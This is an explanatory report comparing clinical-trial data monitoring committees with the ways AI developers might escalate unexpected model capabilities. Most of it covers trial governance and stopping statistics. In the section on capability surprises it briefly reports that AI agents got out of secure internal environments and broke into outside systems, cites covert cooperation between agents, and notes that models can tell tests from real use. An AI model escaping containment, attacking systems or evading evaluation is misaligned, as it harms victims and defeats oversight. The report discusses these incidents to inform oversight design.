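# Clinical trial monitoring committees as a model for escalating unexpected AI capabilities

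## What trial monitoring committees do, and what an AI capability surprise is

A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small independent group that reviews the results of a medical trial while it is still running and advises the organisation responsible on whether to continue, change or stop it. Large trials of treatments for serious illness have used such committees since the 1960s, because early results can show that patients are being harmed, and the people running a trial are badly placed to judge those results.

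Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem. Their staff sometimes find, partway through development, that a model can do something consequential. In December 2026, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. When such a capability is unexpected, the company needs to decide how the evidence should reach a body able to pause the work. Medicine has about sixty years of practice with a closely related problem.

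### How a randomised trial works

When a company tests a new drug for people who have had a heart attack, it is the trial's sponsor, which means it starts the trial, pays for it and carries legal responsibility for it. The doctors who run the trial at each hospital are its investigators. They enrol patients who have agreed to take part, and a computer randomly assigns each patient to a treatment group, which gets the drug, or a control group, which gets the standard treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). Random assignment is meant to reduce bias, according to the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's edition of the international standard for trials. With enough patients, the two groups start out much alike, so a large difference in deaths later is probably due to the drug.

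Many trials are also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and usually the sponsor's staff do not either. This keeps people's hopes for the drug from affecting how they treat patients or record symptoms.

Two outside bodies oversee the trial. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the plan before the first patient enrols, and continues to review the trial afterwards. A government regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the trial may go ahead and later whether the drug may be sold. But the ethics board generally sees only blinded results, according to the FDA's draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

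An invented example shows the gap this leaves. Suppose the trial has 2,000 patients spread evenly over 50 hospitals, and so far 60 people have died in the treatment group and 40 in the control group. The average hospital has seen two deaths among its 40 patients, all of whom already had bad hearts. No investigator could tell from this that anything was wrong. The difference appears only when somebody breaks the blinding and adds up the deaths in each group across all the hospitals. An analysis made before the trial is complete is called an interim analysis, and results shown separately for each group are called unblinded data.

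Whoever sees 60 against 40 then has a hard decision to make about whether to stop the trial. Peter Armitage, a British statistician who spent decades on the problem, explained the difficulty in an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (2013). If the trial stops too early, its result will be imprecise, and doctors may never settle the matter, because a second trial would mean giving more patients a treatment that already looks worse. If it stops too late, too many patients will have had the inferior treatment. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, described this as a conflict of interest between the patients about to enter the trial and everyone else who needs a reasonably definite answer. The decision is easy only in extreme cases. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants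 and Protecting Data Integrity*, wrote that if a trial ended with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other, critics would rightly ask why nobody had stopped it sooner.

### Why trials acquired a separate committee

In early randomised trials, the people who looked at interim results were mostly those running or funding the trial. According to Ellenberg, they had no generally accepted numerical criteria for stopping, and those involved in a trial often knew its results as they accumulated. Many trials stopped as soon as a difference looked statistically significant, which led to more false alarms and false breakthroughs.

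The change came largely through one American trial, the Coronary Drug Project. It began enrolling patients in 1965 and compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo, in 8,341 people who had already had a heart attack, at 53 sites. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman tell its history in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006). The National Heart Institute, a government body, sponsored the trial. From the start, the trial had a Policy Board of senior scientists who took no part in running it, and who advised on design and on dropping investigators who performed badly. But nobody was sure how best to organise such a large trial, and in 1967 the Institute commissioned a report from a group under Bernard Greenberg.

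Greenberg's group thought a board of outside experts "almost essential". They also wrote that "a mechanism must be developed for early termination if unusual circumstances dictate". Their examples were data that answered the question sooner than planned, a study that turned out to be unable to meet its aims, and scientific advances elsewhere that made the study pointless. The Institute was to end a study "only with the advice and on the recommendation of consultants". So the outside experts were partly a check on the funder, which might otherwise have shut down a study for its own reasons.

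The project's investigators continued to receive the accumulating results until 1968. In April of that year, the Policy Board recommended that the investigators stop seeing the results and that a new Safety Monitoring Committee review them regularly instead. The committee reported any concerns to the Policy Board, which made recommendations to the Institute.

This first committee was hardly independent by present standards. DeMets and colleagues list its original members as staff of the National Heart Institute, staff of the centre that collected the data, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the director of the laboratory that read the heart tracings, and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later. The project first kept the results from the people treating patients, and separating the reviewers from the sponsor took longer.

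According to the FDA's summary, the reasoning behind both steps was that somebody had to watch the accumulating data to keep patients safe, but people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about the data. An investigator who has spent years on a drug will be inclined to dismiss a bad trend as chance. One who learns of a good trend may stop putting patients into the control group, leaving the trial unable to show whether the drug works. DeMets and colleagues add that a committee may have to make recommendations against the interests of investigators and sponsors, including ending the trial, so people with a financial or intellectual stake in the outcome should stay out of its deliberations.

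The FDA dates trial monitoring committees to the early 1960s, while Armitage thought the Coronary Drug Project's committee of 1968 might have been the first. The Heart Institute built a separate reviewing committee into essentially all its later multicentre trials, other US government institutes developed their own systems, and by the 1970s such committees were common. Statistical methods for repeated looks at data developed alongside the committees, and *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a review of the Institute's early work, traces this research back to Greenberg's recommendation of periodic review. Drug companies began using the committees more widely from the 1990s, at first mainly in trials of conditions that kill or disable.

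The committee has remained an adviser throughout this time. Its task under the international guideline is to "recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial", and the FDA states that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to discontinue. The advice carries weight because the committee is often the only oversight group that has seen the results by treatment group, so a sponsor that overrules it does so with less information than the committee had.

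### How developers build and test an AI model

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve the models' outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which staff can test while training continues.

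Post-training then prepares the model for use. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. The rewards may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They may also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory or the ability to run programs. A model that uses such tools to pursue goals is an AI agent.

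Testing a checkpoint is the closest equivalent in AI development to an interim analysis, but a series of checkpoints without surprises is less reassuring than a series of interim results without them, because a pretraining checkpoint has not yet had reinforcement learning or been given tools. The *Report* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models bigger. A developer that tested only during pretraining would therefore miss much of the change in capabilities.

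Most capability tests are sets of tasks with a score at the end. Some check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has named in advance and at which it says it will add safeguards or stop. The standard example is the ability to help someone make biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards, without requiring proof of danger, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. Developers set out these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

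A model can affect the world before its public release, because developers can use it inside the company first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about models in internal use. Unlike the sponsor of a blinded trial, the developer also sees the test results before anyone else. Its own employees run the tests and read the scores, and they don't need a code held by an outside party to interpret them.

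### Three kinds of capability surprise

A capability surprise is evidence that an AI model can do something consequential that its developer had not expected at that stage. The definition does not cover whether the model tends to use that ability, or how reliably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, rightly separates these questions, because completing a task once in a test shows little about when a model would attempt it elsewhere. Surprises arise in at least three ways, which leave different amounts of time to respond.

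One kind of capability surprise is a score far above forecast. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working under competition-like conditions, each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Whether such a result is a surprise depends on what the developer had predicted. It clearly is if the team had written down "two out of six", but a team with no written forecast can persuade itself afterwards that it expected the result, and so see nothing to escalate. Where a forecast does exist, this kind of surprise is the easiest to manage, because the model may still be in training and only a few people may have access to it.

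Another kind of surprise is an ability that appears only after better elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, or after somebody gives the model new tools. The weights may have changed slightly or not at all. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by training existing ones further on as few as 1,000 worked examples from a stronger system. Such a small number suggests but does not prove that much of the ability was already present and that earlier tests had missed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the capabilities that matter in a given setting from those that testers have adequately assessed. Tests sample particular tasks, and may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that the model will have in use. A capability that matters but that testers have not adequately assessed may come to light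 months after the developer declared the model safe, when the model is already in wide use.

The remaining kind is an ability that an incident reveals. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into outside companies' systems, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). The evidence of such an ability arrives with the harm, which leaves no time to deliberate beforehand. More testing before deployment will not entirely solve the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until deployment.

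### The four links of escalation

Escalation means passing evidence from the people who find it to the people with authority to act on it. It requires four steps in sequence, and if any one of them fails, the work continues.

Escalation starts with detection, which requires someone to produce the evidence and recognise it as evidence. In a modern trial, this is largely the job of an independent statistician, who works outside the sponsor's trial team and prepares the unblinded results. At an AI developer, it may fall to a test team, an engineer who notices something odd in the records of a training run, or the victim of a break-in.

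The next step is reporting the evidence to people who can assess it. A trial committee works under a charter, a written agreement that fixes in advance what it will see and when it will meet, so the results go to the committee on schedule whether or not anyone is worried. Without such a rule, an employee reports a strange result only after deciding that it is worth a senior colleague's time, and perhaps a delay to the product.

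A data monitoring committee's job is judgement, which means deciding whether the effect is real, how serious it is and what the developer or sponsor should do about it. The committee is only one part of the monitoring arrangement, and a developer that copied it without the statistician and the charter would have a panel of experts with no evidence to review.

Last, someone must have, and use, the authority to pause the work. In the Coronary Drug Project, the National Heart Institute held that authority, two steps above the committee that reviewed the data. For an AI model, it lies first with the developer's own leadership, though governments have begun to intervene. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks in *New Model Releases From OpenAI,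 SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026). The authority must also cover the work itself. After AI companies disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). This addresses the risk to the networks but leaves open who, if anyone, should decide whether work on the models continues.

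## What the rules and surveys say about reporting, conflicts and confidentiality in trials

Sponsors of medical trials have detailed written guidance on every step between a bad result and a decision to stop, but little of it is law. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency trials that an ethics board has allowed to enrol patients without getting consent from all of them. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The FDA strongly recommends a committee where patients are at risk of death or serious illness. Under the EMA's edition of the international good-practice guideline, a sponsor "may consider" setting one up.

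The FDA issued its main guidance on trial monitoring committees in 2006 and a draft replacement in February 2024. Advarra, a company that provides services to trial sponsors, writes in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* that the draft "isn't final and isn't currently in effect", so the 2006 version still stands. The draft better reflects the agency's current thinking, but even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), an American body that develops recommendations on running trials, gives fuller advice on what to do when a committee and its sponsor disagree.

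### From the hospital to the statistician

Suppose a patient in the treatment group dies in the invented heart trial, which has 2,000 patients at 50 hospitals. The investigator records the death on a form and sends it to a data coordinating centre, which collects the forms from all the hospitals and checks their quality. Under the international guideline, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, since it could then change them without anyone noticing.

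Somebody may also have to decide whether the death counts as an outcome in the trial. A death from a second heart attack probably would, but one in a car crash might not. Sponsors can appoint a separate adjudication committee to decide, whose members don't know which treatment the patient received. The monitoring committee should not make these decisions, because its members have seen the results by group and that could bias their judgment of doubtful cases. CTTI allows the monitoring committee to look at data that hasn't yet been cleaned or adjudicated, so a backlog in that work need not delay a warning.

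The data centre then passes the data to the independent statistician. CTTI recommends doing this on a regular schedule throughout the trial, not only before meetings, so that the statistician can respond if the committee suddenly wants an analysis. The statistician writes a report in two parts. The sponsor receives the open part, which contains pooled figures such as enrolment, dropouts and late data. The closed part shows deaths and other outcomes by treatment group. Some reports label the groups A and B to conceal the treatments, but the FDA treats such results as unblinded anyway. Anyone who saw 60 deaths under A and 40 under B would know that one treatment was doing worse, and the side effects might well reveal which one.

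Statisticians have argued for years about whether this person should come from outside the trial team. Traditionally, the trial's main statistician did the job. Ellenberg illustrates the problem with a trial testing whether a drug improves heart failure. Halfway through, another trial reports that a related drug has little effect on heart failure but helps patients live longer, so the sponsor considers changing its main measure to survival. If the statistician advising on the change already knows that survival looks good in the interim results, critics can fairly ask whether the advice would have been the same had survival looked bad.

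A second, independent statistician avoids this. The FDA recommended the arrangement in 2006, and most industry trials have adopted it. But an outsider may know the trial less well and so explain the results less clearly to the committee. Some statisticians would prefer to leave the interim analysis with the main statistician and bring in a new one only if someone proposes changing the design. By 2012 Ellenberg thought opinion was moving towards keeping interim results from the people making day-to-day decisions. The independent statistician presents the results but does not vote, unlike the committee's own statistician.

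### Open and closed sessions

The charter sets out what the committee will see, when it will meet, how many members must attend, which questions it will address and what recommendations it may make. It also includes the statistical criteria for stopping the trial early. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, but both have to agree to it. The FDA wants every member to agree to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, because people might suspect that the results had influenced any procedure written later.

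Charters have become longer and more detailed since 2006. CTTI wants them to be short, free of legal language, and written in a way that "empowers rather than handicaps" the committee. A detailed charter protects the committee from accusations that it changed the rules during the trial, but no charter can anticipate everything, and a committee that has to find permission in its charter before acting will be slow to react to something new.

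A meeting usually begins with an open session on enrolment, missing data and news from other trials. The sponsor's representatives and the investigators may attend this session, but they leave before the committee members go through the closed part of the report with the statistician. The members look at benefits as well as harms, even when their main concern is safety, because they can't tell whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing whether the drug works. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. It also warns that repeated checks can produce false signs of harm as well as of benefit.

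Under CTTI's recommendations, the committee may request extra analyses or call an unscheduled meeting without notifying the sponsor or the investigators. This matters because a sponsor that learned of such a meeting would guess that something had happened in the data.

A sponsor pays for a trial and is legally responsible for it, but it is kept from seeing the interim results because knowing them could lead it to bias the trial, deliberately or otherwise. Suppose it learned that its drug was not reducing deaths but seemed to be shortening hospital stays. It could make hospital stays the main measure, and then report a result that might have been luck as a success. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can also change its trial's design in response to important news from another trial, without being accused of picking the change that suits its data. The FDA wants charters to rule out any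 role for the committee in redesigning a trial after it has seen unblinded results.

A single number can reveal how a treatment is doing. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) describes a cardiovascular trial whose investigators asked their funder for more money. Before agreeing, the funder wanted to know the trial's adaptive conditional power, which is the probability that the trial will reach a statistically significant result if it runs to completion, given the events so far and assuming that the treatment works as well as the trial's plan supposed. A high value suggests that the treatment is ahead and a low one suggests that it isn't, even though the figure lists no deaths and names no group. The monitoring committee therefore refused to share it, with the support of the trial's steering committee and lead investigator.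 It gave the funder a different calculation, meant to show that the trial could still answer its question while hiding how the treatment was doing.

This argument for secrecy applies when a study compares groups of people whose treatment and assessment can change once someone knows the trend. An AI company has much less reason to hide a model's test scores from its own managers, since their knowing a score does not change what the model can do.

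### From recommendation to decision

After most reviews the committee recommends no change, and the FDA accepts a one-sentence report saying so. If the members are worried about the 60 deaths against 40, they can recommend steps short of ending the trial. The sponsor could suspend enrolment until the risk is clearer, lower the dose, or exclude a type of patient who seems especially at risk. The committee can also recommend telling patients about the new risk and asking those already in the trial whether they still consent.

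Any such recommendation should go to the sponsor in writing, with its reasons and the minimum of data that the sponsor needs for a reasonable decision. The data are kept to a minimum because the trial may continue, whether the sponsor rejects the advice or accepts a change, and the sponsor can't forget what it has learned. The FDA also sees value in a conversation, with a chance to ask questions. CTTI suggests that the sponsor send written comments instead, presumably because people reveal things by accident when they talk.

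For the same reason, CTTI recommends sending the advice to a steering committee or a group of the sponsor's leaders with authority to act on it, not to the people who run the trial. Sometimes a few of these leaders need to see the unblinded results before they can decide whether to stop. Borg Debono and colleagues note that if they decide to continue the trial, those who saw the results should have no part in later decisions about it.

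CTTI expects a sponsor that accepts a major recommendation to inform the regulator and the ethics boards. The FDA goes further and advises sponsors to report every recommendation related to the product's safety, including those prompted by side effects that do not meet the legal definition of serious.

When the sponsor disagrees with the committee's recommendations, the two should first try to resolve the matter under a procedure in the charter. If they fail, the sponsor decides. CTTI recommends that the sponsor then send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendations to the regulators and ethics boards, which may act on their own assessment of the dispute.

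The procedure has weak points. It sets no number of days, only "an appropriate time period", and it relies on the sponsor to report that it has overruled its own advisers. The committee doesn't normally have its own line to the regulator. CTTI treats direct contact as rare and says the committee and sponsor should agree on a process for it beforehand. When the FDA wants to speak to a committee about safety information from another trial, it may ask the sponsor to arrange the meeting. The FDA may also request the committee's meeting records after the trial ends, which is one deterrent to silence.

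A sponsor can also avoid an open disagreement by influencing the advice before anyone writes it down. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the successor to the institute that sponsored the Coronary Drug Project, used to have its own staff in the sessions where committees discussed unblinded results. According to a 2009 account that Ellenberg cites, when the institute was unhappy with a committee's recommendations, it worked with the committee to revise them into ones the institute would accept. This leaves no dispute to report. Ellenberg objected that it undermined the idea of an independent committee, particularly because many members depended on government grants for their own research and might not want to persist with unwelcome advice. The institute later changed its policy to let committees meet without its staff. Another US government sponsor, the National Institute of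 Allergy and Infectious Diseases, excluded staff who had any scientific involvement in a study from monitoring its interim results.

### Reporting deadlines and the clinical hold

A sponsor in the United States has a separate legal duty to report some dangers without waiting for the next committee meeting. The deadlines are in the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a section of the online edition of US federal regulations. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the file a sponsor submits to the FDA to test an unapproved drug in people.) If there is evidence that the drug may have caused an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it must notify the FDA and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that the information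 qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that deliberates slowly therefore delays the 15-day deadline, although the rule also requires it to investigate all safety information promptly.

The sponsor of a trial keeps an investigator brochure, a document setting out what it knows about the drug and its risks. A reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure omits it or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, which can be a sign of mild liver trouble. A reaction is also unexpected if the brochure describes it as typical of similar drugs but not as something seen with this one. Because the sponsor's expectations are written down, it cannot claim afterwards that it expected a reaction missing from the brochure, whereas an AI developer without a written forecast can make that claim about a new capability.

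The evidence needed for a report depends on the event. A single case is enough for Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction strongly associated with drugs. One or more cases may be enough for a ruptured tendon, which few people in a trial would otherwise suffer. For problems that are common among the patients regardless of treatment, the sponsor needs a comparison showing that they occur more often in the treatment group. Findings in animals or laboratory tests also count if they suggest a significant risk to people. The sponsor can report a reaction and still deny that the drug caused it, which makes early reporting less risky for the sponsor.

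These deadlines would probably not have applied to most of the 60 deaths against 40. The heart trial is designed to measure deaths, and the sponsor ordinarily reports such outcomes to the FDA as the trial's plan describes, outside the 7-day and 15-day system. An exception is a death that by itself suggests the drug was the cause, such as one from a violent allergic reaction. The rest look like ordinary deaths from heart disease. According to the FDA draft, if the committee makes a recommendation because serious events are more common in the treatment group, the sponsor must investigate whether the finding is reportable.

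The FDA can intervene itself through a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the agency's comments to a sponsor about a trial are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them.

The FDA can put a trial on hold if patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. Under the second ground, the FDA doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous before it stops a trial, and a sponsor gains nothing by not investigating the risks.

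The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, but it can skip this step if patients are in immediate and serious danger. The director of the division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, typically orders the hold and can do so by telephone. The FDA must then explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Under a hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. The sponsor must answer every deficiency in writing. The FDA reviews a complete response within 30 days, and the trial stays suspended until the agency tells the sponsor it may proceed. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration.

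The regulator's power to impose a hold gives the committee's advice much of its weight. The committee cannot stop a trial itself, but if a sponsor ignores its written warning, the regulator may read the same warning and stop the trial with a phone call.

### Who appoints the members, and whom they may work for

The sponsor generally appoints the monitoring committee's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, and pays them. The FDA accepts this and tries to limit the harm with conflict-of-interest rules. Apart from their fee, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People known for strong views about the treatment are also usually unsuitable, since they may be unable to read the data objectively. The sponsor vets members for both kinds of conflict.

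The international guideline calls for "managed conflicts of interest" rather than none at all. CTTI accepts that senior researchers will often have past connections with a sponsor. It considers disclosure sufficient when the connection is minor, such as having served several years earlier on a committee for a different product of the same company. Members should declare any new connections at every meeting, and may have to resign. CTTI also advises against meeting at the sponsor's premises or in particularly luxurious places.

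Ellenberg lists harder cases, in which a candidate owns a few shares in the company, gives paid talks for it, or is an investigator in a trial of one of its other drugs. Sponsors often exclude such people, but not always. The chair of the committee for one important trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, for instance, turned out to have had substantial financial ties to its manufacturer. Nobody can prove whether such a tie has affected a member's judgement, so it damages trust in the committee even if the member behaved impeccably.

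The researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for it, and the FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence may eliminate the most knowledgeable candidates. The sponsor's own staff may also know things about the trial that the committee needs to hear. The FDA lets them speak to the committee, within limits on which sessions they attend, which data they see and what they discuss. Anyone assembling an independent panel on advanced AI would face the same difficulty, because much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies.

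Some critics have proposed that a public body choose the monitoring committee members for company trials. Ellenberg thought this went too far, because one organisation could hardly find suitable experts for every trial the industry runs. She suggested that a central ethics board or the FDA might instead review the sponsor's choices and reject members with conflicts of interest. Even this would need much more money and staff.

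Members also run a legal risk. Ellenberg knew of colleagues who had been consulted in lawsuits involving committee members, but the parties had settled them all under confidentiality agreements, leaving little to cite. Companies often agree to cover members' legal costs, but the company's lawyers would then be defending the member while owing their first duty to the company, and the two might want to give different accounts of who knew what. Several US government institutes have arranged coverage through contractors. Ellenberg would have preferred members to buy their own insurance and recover the cost through their fees, but insurers had too little information about past cases to set a price.

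### What surveys show about practice

The guidance describes how committees should work, but there is less evidence about how they work in practice. For their 2017 review, Borg Debono and colleagues searched four databases and the websites of regulators and other organisations for documents on whether committees should share interim results with outsiders. Of the 162 documents they found, 129 (about 80%) were based on their authors' own views, 27 were guidelines and only six were surveys.

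Of the 162 documents, 71 took the position that interim results should stay with the committee, 73 agreed but allowed exceptions, and 18 favoured sharing. Borg Debono and colleagues collected eleven circumstances that might justify sharing interim results, six of them with a real example. Several concern safety. For instance, if a worrying but uncertain side effect appears in one trial while a similar trial is still running, the first trial's committee might warn the second's. The two trials would then no longer provide fully independent confirmation of each other.

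Three of the surveys are American and three are British, and the British ones have the most revealing figures. DAMOCLES, a large study of monitoring practice that Grant and colleagues published in 2005 for the UK's health technology assessment programme, found "near unanimity" in the literature that interim data should be confidential. But in its survey of organisations' policies, from 2001 and 2002, only three of the 17 funders, regulators and other bodies that answered the question about access restricted it to the committee and the trial statistician. Seven reported that everyone except the trial's participants could see interim data or results, and six that key staff of the institution could. In a separate DAMOCLES survey of people running trials, ten of the 20 who answered thought that committees could share interim results where necessary, and many of the ten mentioned safety. Six had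 no provision for sharing them and four were opposed.

The contrast between principle and policy is striking, but it rests on 17 answers given more than twenty years ago, before the FDA issued its 2006 guidance. The published summary also doesn't distinguish between results broken down by treatment group and pooled results, which are much less sensitive.

In a 2011 survey by Tereskerz and colleagues, all 40 biostatisticians who answered said the sponsor should be kept blind to interim results, as did 119 of 152 principal investigators (78%) and 34 of 54 community members of ethics boards (63%). The review does not include reasons from those who said no, so it is unclear whether they misunderstood the statistical argument or thought that a sponsor responsible for patients' safety ought to know. Response rates ranged from 31% among the investigators to 51% among the biostatisticians, and people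 with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

These surveys recorded people's beliefs or their organisations' policies, not whether committees reduce harm. A committee can follow every recommendation on independence and secrecy and still miss a danger or stop a useful trial for no good reason. Comparing deaths in trials with and without committees would not show whether committees reduce harm either. Sponsors tend to appoint committees for the most dangerous trials, which would probably have more deaths even if the committees did an excellent job. A fair test would assign committees at random to trials of similar risk, but an ethics board would probably not agree to leave half of the riskiest trials without one.

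## Stopping boundaries and the statistics of repeated testing

A committee that checks a trial's results often enough will eventually see a worrying or exciting difference between the groups, even if the treatment does nothing. The statistical criteria in its charter exist mainly to deal with this problem.

In the invented heart trial, 60 people in the treatment group and 40 in the control group have died. If the drug had no effect, each death would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 10, the square root of 100. The actual difference is 20, twice the typical amount. Statisticians call this ratio, here 2.0, the z-score. A drug with no effect gives a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and by convention researchers call such a result statistically significant. They also report a p-value,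 the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug has no effect. A z-score of 2.0 has a p-value of about 0.046, so a committee that looked only once would call 60 against 40 significant.

Committees examine the data more than once, and each look adds to the risk of a false positive. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), from a course on clinical trials, gives the probability that an ineffective treatment will appear significant at least once if the committee tests at the 5% level at every look. The probability is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. A false positive is certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

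If each look used entirely new patients, the chance of at least one false positive would rise to 22.6% over five looks (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40.1% over ten. The real figures are lower because each interim analysis includes all the patients from the previous one, so the results tend to be similar. This difference between overlapping and fresh data matters a good deal for AI tests.

### Four ways to set a boundary

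The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. A stopping boundary is a level of evidence, fixed in advance, at which the committee should consider stopping. Statisticians have proposed several boundaries, which differ mainly in how much evidence they require early in the trial.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that the boundary should be the same at every look. For five looks, the z-score must pass 2.41, a p-value of 0.0158. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the boundary should start very high and fall. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives their boundary at look k of five as 2.04 × √(5/k). The Haybittle–Peto rule, the oldest of the three, requires a very high z-score at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. Haybittle and Peto suggested interim z-scores of 3 or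 3.5, and a common modern version uses 3.29, a p-value of 0.001.

In 1983, K. K. Gordon Lan and David DeMets instead specified how much of the permitted 5% false-positive risk, called alpha, the committee could have used, or "spent", by each stage of the trial. The table shows the boundaries for five equally spaced looks, with p-values in brackets, and the cumulative alpha spent under two common Lan–DeMets schedules.

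| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto | Alpha spent, Pocock type | Alpha spent, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) | 1.48% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) | 2.62% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0084) | 3.29 (0.001) | 3.54% | 0.76% |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.0226) | 3.29 (0.001) | 4.32% | 2.44% |
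| 5 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.0414) | 1.96 (0.05) | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is easier to understand as a count of deaths than as a z-score. If the heart trial's expected total is 200 deaths, the boundary is a gap of about 29 deaths between the groups at every look. Under Pocock's boundary, the required gap grows from about 15 deaths at the first look to 34 at the last. The current gap of 20, after 100 deaths, would cross neither boundary.

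Pocock's boundary gives the best chance of stopping early, but it makes the final test stricter, and Pocock himself recommends against it. Penn State's *Lesson 9*, from an online course, describes a trial with three looks that finishes with a p-value of 0.035. That result would be significant if nobody had looked earlier, but it does not meet Pocock's boundary of 0.0221. A trial that uses this boundary therefore needs more patients to compensate. In the University of Washington's example, a trial needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks, 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming-type looks, and 195 with four Pocock-type looks.

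The Haybittle–Peto rule is easy to use and has few disadvantages, but the sudden drop in its threshold at the final look can produce an odd result. A z-score of 2.5 at the fourth of five looks would not be high enough to stop the trial. If the score then fell to 2.0 at the fifth, the trial would count as a success, even though the evidence had become weaker.

These three boundaries assume that the committee will look at the data a set number of times at equal intervals, which real committees rarely manage. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people, planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after long discussion the committee ended the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the committee had met according to the calendar rather than after equal numbers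 of deaths. They also asked what boundary would have applied if it had called an extra meeting. DeMets and Lan developed alpha spending in response.

Under alpha spending, only the schedule has to be fixed beforehand. It depends on t, the fraction of the planned information collected so far, which in a trial of survival is the number of deaths divided by the number expected. For a 2.5% chance of a false positive in one direction, the two schedules are:

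- O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)
- Pocock type: 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table doubles these amounts to cover both directions. At each look, the statistician chooses a z-score boundary so that a useless treatment's probability of crossing it for the first time equals the newly released probability. In the University of Washington's example, a trial planned for 200 deaths has interim looks after 58 and 110 deaths. The O'Brien–Fleming schedule gives boundaries of 4.00 and 2.81 at those looks and 1.97 at the end.

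A committee could abuse this freedom by looking more often when the results get close to the boundary. According to DeMets and Lan, more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the false-positive rate under either schedule. But someone who tried their hardest to exploit a badly chosen schedule could double that rate.

### Futility, and why harm needs less proof

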